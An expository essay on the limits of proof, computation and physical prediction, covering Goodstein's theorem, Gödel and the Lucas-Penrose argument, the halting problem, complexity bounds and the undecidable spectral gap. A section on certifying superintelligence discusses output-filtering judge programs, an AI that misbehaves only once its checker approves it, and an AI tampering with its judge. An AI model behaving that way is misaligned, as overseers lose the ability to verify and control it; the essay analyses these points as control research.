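The proof uses the last column of the table. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the others comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and so on. In the last column ω replaces the base, so changing the base leaves the ordinal the same. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. In the sequence that starts at 4, for example, the number rises to 26, but its ordinal falls from ω^ω to ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends. A step down from ω,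 for instance, lands on an ordinary number, perhaps a very large one, and only finitely many steps can follow. The ordinal therefore eventually reaches 0, and the number reaches 0 with it.

Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number, because a long enough calculation establishes it. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove that this happens for every starting number. The reason goes back to Gentzen, who had proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent if certain falling sequences of ordinals always end. By the second theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that they do.

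Goodstein came close to discovering this himself. Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, cites letters showing that Goodstein claimed unprovability in the first version of his paper. The logician Paul Bernays, who refereed it, objected that Goodstein let the base rise by any amount at each step, and that Peano arithmetic cannot even express a statement about every possible way of raising it. Goodstein removed the claim, although Rathjen shows that a restricted version would have worked.

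Peano arithmetic's inability to prove the theorem has nothing to do with how hard the theorem is to understand. Mathematicians had a short proof for 38 years before anyone knew that Peano arithmetic could not prove it.

### The theorems and a superintelligence

If a superintelligence is a computer program, an algorithm can list every mathematical sentence that it would ever accept as proved, given unlimited time. If these sentences are consistent and include basic arithmetic, the first theorem implies that there is a truth about whole numbers that the superintelligence will never prove. Making it faster does not help, because the list already includes everything that it would accept after any amount of time.

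If a computer could simulate both a superintelligence and the surroundings it learns from, the two would together amount to one larger program, and the same argument would apply. Learning from its surroundings would then not exempt the superintelligence from the theorems. Being inconsistent would exempt it, but it would gain little from that.

The theorems therefore limit both a superintelligent computer and any formal system that people use. They don't show that a superintelligence could prove things that people never could, because that would require a comparison of what each can prove, which the theorems don't provide.

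### The argument that people surpass every machine

Some philosophers have used the theorems to argue for a gap in the other direction. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves that "minds cannot be explained as machines". If he was right, people could see truths that no superintelligent computer could ever prove. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a machine produces exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can know.
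2. The machine's output is then that of a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.
3. So the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence.
4. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the machine does not produce everything that the mathematician can know.

The standard objection is to the fourth step, and goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel proved that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The system can prove this conditional too, so knowing it gives the mathematician no advantage. To conclude that the sentence is true, she must also know that the system is consistent, and if the system matches everything she can know, it may be far too complicated for her to tell.

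Even experts can be wrong about much simpler systems. In a letter to Gödel in July 1932, the logician Alonzo Church suggested that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who trusted such a system and followed Lucas's advice would declare that false sentence true.

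Cheng presents a result by Stanisław Krajewski that states this difficulty precisely. It concerns any mechanical procedure that, like Lucas's argument, takes any machine whose output is consistent and supplies a sentence the machine does not produce. Krajewski showed that the procedure's answers, taken together, are inconsistent. Because the procedure is mechanical, some machine produces exactly those answers. If they were consistent, the procedure would have to supply a sentence that this machine does not produce, but the machine produces every sentence the procedure supplies. The procedure goes wrong because it also gives answers for some inconsistent machines. No algorithm can always tell consistent machines from inconsistent ones, just as none can always tell which programs will eventually stop. Lucas could reply that a person does not follow a mechanical procedure, but that would assume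 what he set out to prove.

The physicist Roger Penrose defends a more careful version in *Foreword to A Computable Universe* (2012). He argues that if we trust a system to prove only truths, we must also trust that it is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove that 2 = 3. Trusting the system therefore leads us to a truth that it cannot prove. This is correct for any system we know and trust, but it does not follow that we could do the same with an unknown program that describes our own reasoning.

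Penrose replies to three objections. The first is that mathematicians make mistakes. He answers that they can correct them, and that what matters is the ideal they are aiming at. The second is that the program behind human reasoning might be unimaginably complicated, but he thinks its size is irrelevant to what is possible in principle. The third, which Gödel himself raised and Penrose takes most seriously, is that we do not know the program, so we cannot construct its Gödel sentence. Penrose answers that natural selection would be very unlikely to produce an unknowable but sound program for advanced mathematics, since our remote ancestors had no use for one. His example of what such a program would have to handle is Goodstein's theorem, which people can see is true although Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

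This reply relies on evolution, not on Gödel, and Goodstein's theorem does little to support it. The theorem is provable in ZFC, so a computer working in ZFC can prove it too. The example shows only that mathematicians use more than Peano arithmetic, which nobody disputes. Evolution also gave people general abilities that they later put to new uses, such as playing chess, which did not help their ancestors either.

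The theorems rule out something narrower. Using a precise set of assumptions about what an ideal mathematician can know, William Reinhardt proved that she cannot know of any particular program that it produces exactly what she can know. But the same assumptions allow her to be equivalent to some program, and Timothy Carlson proved that they even allow her to know that she is, though she cannot know which one. Gödel drew only a cautious either-or conclusion from his theorems. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) adds what it calls the obvious way out, which Turing suggested: giving up the assumption that an intelligent mind is consistent.

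The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's and Penrose's fail, although Cheng notes that critics agree less about where they fail. Even if human brains used some physical process that no computer can imitate, as Penrose claims, incompleteness would still apply. Penrose himself accepts that a diagonal argument also works against idealised devices more powerful than any computer.

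### Axioms that people could not justify

The theorems do allow one kind of gap between a superintelligence and people. The superintelligence might rely on true axioms that people cannot justify. It could then prove things that people could not, including the consistency of every system that people trust.

*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) distinguishes between choosing assumptions and proving things from them. The incompleteness theorems limit what can be proved from assumptions, but not how well a mind can choose them. The paper finds no reason why a machine could not choose assumptions too, since people do it fallibly and without a precise method. A superintelligence might do it much better than people do.

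This might matter for the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. Mathematicians have no agreed reason to add either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom. If a superintelligence announced a new axiom that settled the matter, people could read the axiom, and a computer could check each step of the proof. People would understand the claim and how the conclusion followed, but they might have no reason to believe the axiom.

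People would still have some ways to evaluate the axiom. If it implied that every whole number has some easily checked property, they could test millions of numbers, and one exception would show that the axiom was false. A long run of successes would be only weak evidence for it, because the first exception might be too large for anyone to reach. People could also ask whether the axiom explains things they already know, or follows naturally from a picture of sets that they find convincing. Set theorists already argue for large cardinal axioms in roughly this way, without being able to prove them.

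The parallel with the event horizon thesis is therefore real but weak. The theorems imply that there is always a stronger system for a superintelligence to use. They do not show that it could tell which stronger systems are sound, or that people could never find out. A person may also fully understand an axiom without being able to justify it. An axiom that used a concept no human mind could form would be a deeper obstacle, but Gödel's work does not imply that such concepts exist.

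Stronger axioms can also make a practical difference to statements that people could prove without them, because, as Gödel pointed out in 1936, moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs enormously. His method for constructing *G* can also produce a sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true, because a shorter proof would lead to a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it. But any proof in Peano arithmetic must be at least a googolplex of symbols long, and the observable universe has far too few atoms to write that down. A system that can prove Peano arithmetic consistent can prove the sentence with a short argument. Similar sentences exist for any stronger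 system that people adopt, so a superintelligence with still stronger axioms could write out proofs of some statements that people could prove only in principle.

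## Undecidable and infeasible problems in computing

Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove, and related theorems limit what a computer can work out. The theorems about computers bear more directly on a superintelligence, because it would probably be a computer program. Some apply to every computer, however fast. Others distinguish what faster computers can work out from what slower ones can, which is closer to how a superintelligence would compare with people after a singularity.

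### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten eventually stops, while one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they stop. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception. This program runs forever if the conjecture is true and stops if it is false, so anyone who could always tell whether a program stops could settle the conjecture.

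The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop on that input. No algorithm can do this correctly in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose there is such an algorithm, *H*. Given the text of any program and any input, *H* always finishes and correctly prints "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use *H* to write a new program, *D*. Its input is the text of a program, and it runs *H* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
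3. If *H* prints "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops.
4. Now give *D* its own text. If *H* prints "stops", *D* runs forever. If *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops.
5. *H* is therefore wrong about *D*, which contradicts the first step. So *H* cannot exist.

There is nothing suspicious about giving a program its own text. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

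This is a diagonal argument, like Gödel's, and a table shows where the name comes from. Suppose that *A*, *B* and *C* are programs that behave as follows when they receive one another's texts:

| Program | Given the text of *A* | Given the text of *B* | Given the text of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | stops | runs forever | stops |
| *B* | stops | stops | runs forever |
| *C* | runs forever | stops | runs forever |
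| *D* | runs forever | runs forever | stops |

Given a program's text, *D* does the opposite of what that program does when given its own text. The diagonal of the table records what each program does with its own text, so *D*'s row differs from every other row, however many programs we add. If *H* existed, *D* would itself be a program in the table, and its entry on the diagonal would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

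Turing's 1936 paper contains an equivalent result about whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

Half of the halting problem is solvable, because anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does. But a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow, and no algorithm can calculate from a program's length how long to wait before concluding that it will never stop. Mathematicians call the longest running times of programs that do stop, for each program length, the busy beaver numbers.

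### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is about what a program does if the answer depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

Whether a program ever outputs the number 7 is a question of this kind. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is more than a hundred lines long, are not. Neither are questions about its speed, such as whether it stops within a thousand steps when its input is 0, which anyone can answer by running it for a thousand steps.

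The proof shows that an algorithm for any such question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm *S* could always determine whether a program squares its input. To find out whether some program *P* stops on an input *x*, we could write a program *T* that takes a number *n*, runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and outputs *n*². If *P* stops on *x*, *T* squares every number. If it does not, *T* never reaches the squaring and outputs nothing. We could give the text of *T* to *S* without running *T*, and the answer would show whether *P* stops on *x*. Since no algorithm can determine that in every case, *S* cannot exist. The same construction works for other behaviours, with a small change if a program that never outputs anything counts as having the behaviour.

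### Where checking is still possible

Both theorems are about a single algorithm that has to handle every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and often do. The tool T2, for example, can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. Programmers can also write programs that are easy to check. If the number of times each loop repeats is set before the loop begins, the program always stops.

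A formal system can be unable to prove that a specific program runs forever, even when it does. Consider a program that lists every proof in ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the program never stops, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this. The limit is relative to the system, since ZFC with an added axiom that an inaccessible cardinal exists can prove that the program never stops.

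A checker may also print "don't know". The halting proof does not work against such a checker, because *D* can contradict a definite answer but not "don't know". A checker that always printed "don't know" would be useless, but better ones could print it less and less often. The theorem implies only that no checker can both avoid mistakes and always give a definite answer.

The halting problem is decidable for any machine with a fixed amount of memory. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible states. If it receives no outside input and uses no randomness, then within 2^*m* steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. So a checker could run the machine for 2^*m* steps and see whether it has stopped. The checker needs more memory than the machine, but about twice as much is enough to hold a copy of the machine and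 a counter.

For most real machines, the halting problem is infeasible rather than undecidable, because solving it would take too long. A deterministic machine with a million bits of memory, less than an ordinary photograph takes up, could run for up to 2^1,000,000 steps before halting or repeating a state. That number has about 300,000 digits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that engineers who want to be able to check an AI should aim for something like 2^80 steps instead, which a supercomputer performing a billion billion steps a second could complete in about two weeks.

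### Forecasts that an agent can read

The halting proof becomes an argument about prediction if *H* is a forecaster and *D* is an agent that finds out what the forecaster expects and does the opposite. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to a library catalogue that records whether each book will have a sequel. If an author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue says, its entry for that book is bound to be wrong.

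This works only because the author can read the entry before he acts. If the librarian locks the catalogue away, every entry in it may be right, including the author's. The author doesn't need to be cleverer than the librarian either. Suppose a box has red and green buttons and red and green lamps, wired so that each button lights the lamp of the other colour. If a forecaster has to announce which lamp will light by pressing the button of that colour, the forecast will always be wrong. A child who has seen the wiring knows exactly what the box will do, but she can't forecast it correctly by pressing a button.

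The argument therefore gives no reason to think that smarter agents are harder to predict, and it applies equally when a superintelligence predicts a human. If the superintelligence tells you which hand you are about to raise, you can raise the other one, though it may have known beforehand that you would.

In the halting proof, *D* computes the forecast itself by running *H*, which requires a copy of the forecaster and enough time to run it. Greater intelligence can help an agent obtain a forecast this way, because a superintelligence might be able to simulate a human forecaster even if no human could simulate the superintelligence. But an agent can also obtain the forecast without being smarter, for instance if someone reads it out.

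The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the argument to human choices in *A Turing test for free will*. He argues that even someone who decides by completely fixed rules cannot, in general, know in advance what she will decide. She may be able to predict many of her decisions, but if someone keeps asking her beforehand, she will sometimes have to answer wrongly or admit she doesn't know. Lloyd thinks this is why people feel their choices are free.

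### What extra computing power adds

Lloyd also gives a version of the argument for agents with a deadline, since real agents cannot take forever to decide. Suppose every decider has to answer yes or no within a certain number of steps, and silence counts as no. Forecasting is then decidable, because a forecaster can run the decider's program until the time is up. But no forecaster can handle every decider and always finish well before the deadline. If one could, a decider could run that forecaster on its own program and use the remaining time to give the opposite answer.

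Lloyd's proof shows that any method that can predict the decisions of every possible decider is sometimes slow. It does not support his conclusion that nobody can take a shortcut to another person's decision, and that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much computation as making it. For example, if a man always orders the same dish, his wife could predict his order in a second, even if he studies the menu for ten minutes.

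The general result behind Lloyd's argument is the time hierarchy theorem. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965, and Stearns and F. C. Hennie improved it a year later. Let *n* be the length of the input, and let *f*(*n*) and *g*(*n*) be two limits on the number of steps that a computer may take. The theorem is that

if *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) grows more slowly than *g*(*n*), some yes-or-no problems are solvable in time *g* but not in time *f*.

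Multiplying a limit by a constant makes no difference, and a computer must be able to keep track of the limit as it runs, which is possible for all the usual formulas. For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of symbols in the input. The larger limit allows *n* times as many steps, so an input of a thousand symbols gets a thousand times as many.

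The proof is the halting proof with a clock. The program *D* now takes the text of a program, runs that program on its own text until *g*(*n*) steps have passed, and gives the opposite answer if the program finishes in time. Suppose some faster program, *E*, always gave the same answers as *D* but stayed within the limit *f*. On receiving *E*'s text, *D* would have time to run *E* to the end and give the opposite answer, so *E* would be wrong. The factor log *f*(*n*) allows for the extra work of running another program while counting its steps. (If *E*'s text is short, this extra work might still use up the time, so the proof pads the text with useless instructions.)

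This theorem fits the singularity better than the halting problem does. The halting problem is undecidable for a superintelligent computer as well as for people, so it gives neither an advantage. But if people's computers can run only *f* steps and a superintelligence can run *g*, the superintelligence can do things that no method available to people will predict correctly in every case. Its extra computing power lets it do this without reading their forecasts.

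The theorem compares how the two limits grow, so it does not cover a superintelligence that is a million times faster than people at everything. People could reproduce its answers by taking a million times as long, or about 2,700 years for one day of its work.

### What a slower observer can still predict

A long computation may have a shortcut. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a trillion, one at a time, takes a trillion steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer in a few steps. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems have no such shortcut, but it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would work on these problems. The proof uses an artificial problem, which is to give the opposite of whatever answer a program gives about itself. A method that fails on some inputs may also still be right in nearly all the cases that matter.

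A slower observer may also be able to predict a summary of what a program does, even without being able to predict the details. For example, a program might move money between a thousand accounts a trillion times, according to complicated rules. There may be no quick way to work out how much will be in account 412 at the end. But if every transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, anyone who reads the rules can see that the total will stay the same, without following the transfers. Similarly, Deep Blue's builders could expect it to win without knowing its moves.

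Some summaries are harder to predict. In the proof, *D* outputs only a yes or no, and no fast method predicts even that in every case. So the theorem doesn't show whether an observer can predict a particular fact about a superintelligence, such as whether it will ever harm anyone, because that depends on the program and the fact.

Even when there is no shortcut, the obstacle is infeasibility, and the observer may still understand the program. *D* takes only a few sentences to describe, and anyone who reads them knows what it does and why, though they may not have time to work out its answer for a given input.

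### Problems too hard for a superintelligence

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, Nielsen used theorems about computing and the laws of physics to argue that some things will be beyond even a superintelligence. His example from computing was the Succinct Circuit Value problem.

A circuit in this sense is a network of simple gates, each of which combines one or two signals, each a 0 or a 1, into a new one. Computing a circuit's final output is easy if the whole circuit is written out, because you can go through the gates one by one. In the succinct version, you get only a short description that lets you look up any gate by its number and find its type and which gates feed into it. If the gate numbers are 100 bits long, a one-page description can specify a circuit with 2^100 gates. A computer that evaluated a billion billion gates a second would take about 40,000 years to go through them. Complexity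 theorists have proved that, for any ordinary algorithm, the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the length of the description.

Greater speed helps little with problems whose number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the input, *n*. If a problem takes 2^*n* steps and people can solve it up to *n* = 60, a computer a trillion times faster can solve it up to about *n* = 100, because a trillion is about 2^40. If the problem takes only *n*² steps, the same computer can handle inputs a million times longer. A superintelligence that relied on speed would therefore be only slightly ahead of people on exponential problems.

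The proof that Succinct Circuit Value is hard relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which covers ordinary computers that use no randomness. Nielsen wrote that researchers had proved the problem hard for quantum computers too. Almost every expert expects this to be true, but nobody has proved it.

His point also holds for a harder problem. Presburger's arithmetic of addition is complete, and an algorithm can decide every statement in it, so neither Gödel's theorems nor Turing's rule this out. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that for some statements of length *n*, any such algorithm needs at least 2^(2^(*cn*)) steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. No quantum computer can decide all such statements efficiently either, because an ordinary computer could simulate it with at most an exponential slowdown and would then beat this bound.

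A more familiar example is chess, generalised to an *n*-by-*n* board with one king on each side and a number of other pieces that grows with the board. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding which player can force a win from a given position takes an ordinary computer exponential time, though nobody has proved the same for quantum computers. Their proof assumes that no rule ends long games in a draw. If a rule limited games to a moderate number of moves, the problem would still seem very hard, but nobody has proved that it is.

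The theorem doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because an eight-by-eight board has a fixed number of positions. A large enough table could list the correct result for each, and no one has ruled out a much shorter method. The theorem also doesn't rule out a superintelligence playing excellently on larger boards, since a program can play very well without solving the game, as Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov at ordinary chess.

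Nielsen admitted that limits like these were arguably not very interesting, and that most of the important questions about which problems are hard were still open. They remain open, and some have large practical consequences. For example, the codes that protect bank transfers rely on problems whose answers are easy to check but seem very hard to find. Nobody has proved that they are hard to find, so a superintelligence might discover a fast method that people have missed. Presburger's arithmetic, by contrast, has been proved to have no fast general method, even on a quantum computer, so a superintelligence will not find one.

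### Certifying that a superintelligence is harmless

Several writers have argued from undecidability that no program can verify, in general, that a superintelligence is harmless. This is correct if "harmless" means that a program's outputs always meet some exact standard, and "in general" means for every possible program. In the same sense, no program can verify that payroll software calculates wages correctly, yet companies have good grounds for trusting the software they use. A superintelligent checker would face the same limit, so the result does not show a weakness specific to humans.

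The people who run an AI need a guarantee only for that AI, and they can design it to make a proof possible. Melo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI always meets a given standard, but they also describe a simple design that allows such a guarantee. A second program, the judge, inspects each output before anyone sees it. If the output fails, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. The whole system then meets the judge's standard, even if nobody understands the AI inside it. The AI has to finish before the judge can inspect its output, so the designers limit how many steps it may take and, if it runs in a loop, how many times the loop may repeat.

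Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what else is happening in the world. Nobody knows how to turn that into an exact standard, and this difficulty does not depend on Rice's theorem.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) concludes from theorems of this kind that 100 percent guarantees of security are impossible. The judge does provide a complete guarantee, but only that the outputs meet its standard. Nobody can be completely certain that the standard captures every kind of harm or that the hardware works as the designers believe, but this uncertainty does not come from undecidability.

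In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to rule out such exceptions. He accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But an AI that improves itself may turn into a different system, so he argues that its safety would have to hold across all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide such questions in general. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Rice's theorem to show that, for some ways of self-modifying, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

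That conclusion does not follow, because his theorems again concern a single method that works for every case. Suppose an AI can rewrite any part of itself except the judge, and cannot bypass the judge. Its behaviour may keep changing forever, but every version will still meet the judge's standard. Keeping a superintelligence from tampering with the judge might be extremely difficult, but that is an engineering and security problem.

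The proof that no perfect checker exists uses an AI that runs the checker on its own code and misbehaves only if the checker approves it. A real AI might not need to run the checker, since it could infer from being in use that it had passed. A cautious checker can still avoid approving a dangerous AI by rejecting any AI it cannot prove harmless. If it rejects the AI in the proof, that AI behaves well, so the checker has rejected a harmless system. This is the only kind of mistake the proof forces on a cautious checker, and it deprives people of a useful machine without putting them in danger.

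## Undecidability and prediction in physics

Some physical systems can carry out any computation, which makes some questions about their behavior undecidable. Suppose a particle's path can imitate any program, and the particle enters a certain region exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the particle will enter the region would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) dates the first results of this kind mostly to the 1980s and early 1990s.

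### Particles and fluids that compute

Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving in three dimensions, under suitably chosen forces, can act as a Turing machine. The particle's position stores the machine's tape. If the symbols on the tape are decimal digits, the digit under the head and those to its right can be the decimals of a number *x*, and the digits to its left, nearest first, the decimals of *y*. When *x* is 0.314 and *y* is 0.27, for example, the head is reading a 3. If the head moves one square to the right, the 3 passes from *x* to *y*, so *x* becomes 0.14 and *y* becomes 0.327. A point with two coordinates therefore represents the whole tape, and moving the head stretches one coordinate tenfold and shrinks the other.

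This stretching also makes the motion chaotic, which means tiny errors in the starting position grow quickly. An error in the hundredth decimal of *x* reaches the first decimal after 99 moves to the right. But chaos is a problem only for an observer who has measured the position imperfectly. Even someone who knew the exact position of Moore's particle, and could calculate its path as far ahead as she liked, would still have no algorithm that could always tell her whether the particle would ever enter a given region.

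In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady fluid flow in which the path of a drifting particle simulates a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program. So no algorithm can always determine whether a particle released at a given point will reach a given region. Their fluid has no viscosity and flows through a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry they chose for the purpose, so the result does not apply directly to water in a pipe.

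### The spectral gap

Nobody had wanted to predict Moore's particle before he described it. The spectral gap, by contrast, is something physicists have long tried to calculate.

The lowest-energy state of a quantum system is its ground state, and the spectral gap is the energy needed to reach the next state up. The gap determines much of how a material behaves near absolute zero. In a material with a gap, distant parts are only weakly correlated, and when the gap closes the material can change phase. Physicists usually study a grid of particles that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rules everywhere, and ask what happens as the grid grows without limit. The system is gapped if it has a single ground state and the gap stays above some fixed positive size. It is gapless if the possible energies form a continuous range starting at the ground state.

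Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can always tell from the rules of interaction whether a system on a square grid is gapped or gapless. This holds even if someone guarantees that it is one or the other. Their proof builds a Turing machine into the interactions:

1. They choose interactions whose ground state contains every stage of a computation at once, in a quantum superposition, with a clock reading for each stage. Nothing runs in the ordinary sense, because the ground state is a fixed record of the whole computation.
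2. The machine needs an input, a number *n* of any length, but the interactions consist of a fixed quantity of numbers. Cubitt and colleagues hide the digits of *n* in an angle that appears among these numbers. The computation begins with a standard quantum procedure that reads the digits off the angle, and a universal Turing machine then runs on them.
3. An extra interaction adds energy if the record contains a machine that has halted.
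4. The extra energy from one machine shrinks towards zero as its record gets longer, so the grid needs many copies. Cubitt and colleagues use a set of tiles, discovered by Raphael Robinson, that fit together only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares of ever larger sizes, and each square has a copy of the machine along one edge. If the machine halts, the number of squares big enough for it to finish grows with the area of the grid, and the small energies add up without limit.
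5. They combine all this with a system already known to be gapless, and add one state with zero energy. If the machine halts, the added energy lifts the gapless system out of the way and leaves the zero-energy state alone at the bottom. If it never halts, the gapless system's continuous range of energies stays at the bottom.

The grid is therefore gapped, with a gap of at least 1 in suitable units, if the machine halts on *n*, and gapless if it does not. A version of the result also resembles Gödel's theorem. For any consistent axioms that an algorithm can list, there are particular systems they can prove neither gapped nor gapless. Cubitt and colleagues could not identify these systems. They also could not show that any of the famous open questions about gaps, such as Duncan Haldane's 1983 conjecture that certain chains of magnetic particles are gapped, is undecidable in this way.

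Zach (2015), in *an undecidable quantum physics problem*, quotes Cubitt calling the theorem the "first undecidability result for a major physics problem", and asks whether that is true. Seth Lloyd said he had already proved the gap undecidable in the early 1990s. Cubitt, Pérez-García and Wolf (2016) reply in *Comment on "On the uncomputability of the spectral gap"* by distinguishing the gaps of quantum systems in general from those of many-body systems like the grid. The distinction matters because a grid with one simple rule for all neighbours looks much more like a real material than an arbitrary quantum system does.

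### Chains, imperfections and edges

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) shows that the problem is undecidable even for a chain of particles, which seemed likely to be easier than a grid. The tiling trick fails in one dimension because once a tile appears for the second time, whatever followed it before can follow it again, and the pattern can repeat forever. The paper instead uses special markers to divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. If the machine halts, the chain has the least energy when it splits into many segments just long enough for the machine to finish. If it never halts, a single segment fills the chain. The chain is gapless when the machine halts, the reverse of the grid.

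The one-dimensional result is fragile. Each marker adds almost exactly as much energy as its segment removes, and the tiny net reduction shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add a small fixed energy penalty to every marker. Beyond a length that anyone can calculate from the penalty, a segment removes less energy than its marker adds. A machine that needs a longer segment to halt therefore has no effect on the gap, and checking chains up to that length determines whether there is a gap. This family of chains becomes decidable however small the penalty is. Real materials always have small imperfections, so an experimenter has little reason to expect undecidable behaviour from a chain like this. The grid may be more robust, because its repeated copies depend on a rigid pattern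 of tiles instead of a fine balance of energies, but nobody has shown whether it is.

Another doubt about the earlier proofs was that they assumed particular boundaries, where a material can have low-energy states that have nothing to do with its interior. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, define the gap for an infinite system without edges and prove that it is still undecidable, even for chains. They also give an algorithm that produces upper limits on the gap, which get arbitrarily close to the true value as the calculation continues. For a much-disputed magnet on a lattice of triangles and hexagons, it proves that the gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction. No algorithm can produce lower limits that approach the true value for every system. As with the halting problem, only one of the two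 answers can always be confirmed. If the gap is known to be either zero or at least 1, a long enough calculation will confirm that a gapless system is gapless, but no general method will confirm that a gapped one has a gap.

### What remains for finite systems

All these results require something infinite. For a grid of fixed size, the gap comes from a finite table of numbers, and an algorithm can calculate it to any accuracy. *Undecidability of consistency of generalized probabilistic theories* (2026) describes the same situation for the question of whether a proposed physical theory ever predicts a negative probability. Anyone can check a single experiment for this, but no algorithm can decide in general whether experiments of every length pass the check.

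Moore's particle needs unlimited precision instead of unlimited size. The hundredth decimal place of a position in metres represents a distance far smaller than any physicists expect to be able to measure, even in principle, and heat would disturb the particle long before that digit mattered. A real particle could therefore simulate only a machine with a short tape, whose halting problem is decidable.

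One remaining difficulty for finite systems is that prediction can be infeasible. A table listing every joint state of 300 two-state particles would need 2^300 rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many systems, though not all, have good shortcuts.

Small systems can also be misleading. Physicists often calculate the gap for a series of small grids and extrapolate to large ones. Some of the grids in Cubitt and colleagues' proof look gapless at every size up to a threshold, and then suddenly have a gap of 1. No algorithm can calculate the threshold from the interactions in every case. Even a superintelligent computer that knew all the interactions, and had correctly worked out every grid up to a million particles across, could still be wrong about the next one. But Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, and it is an open question whether natural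 materials ever behave like this.

*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives a case where deciding a question differs from proving its answer. A system is frustration-free if a single state minimizes the energy of every interaction. Linear algebra can determine whether this holds for a grid of fixed size. Shiraishi proved that for particles with *d* possible states, there is a size *L*(*d*) such that any system that is frustration-free at that size is frustration-free at every size, so one finite calculation would settle the question for all sizes.

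Yet he also describes a particular system whose interactions encode a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. The system is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent, so if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the system is frustration-free. The two results are compatible because no algorithm can calculate a suitable *L*(*d*) for every *d*, and there is no specific number that ZFC can prove is large enough for this system's *d*. As with Goodstein's theorem, being unprovable does not make the statement hard to understand.

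### Irreducible processes and simple summaries

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a more everyday limit on prediction. He argued that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to go through all the steps. An astronomer, by contrast, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every night in between.

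His main examples are elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes black if it or its right-hand neighbour is black, unless all three cells are black. In work published in 2004, Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

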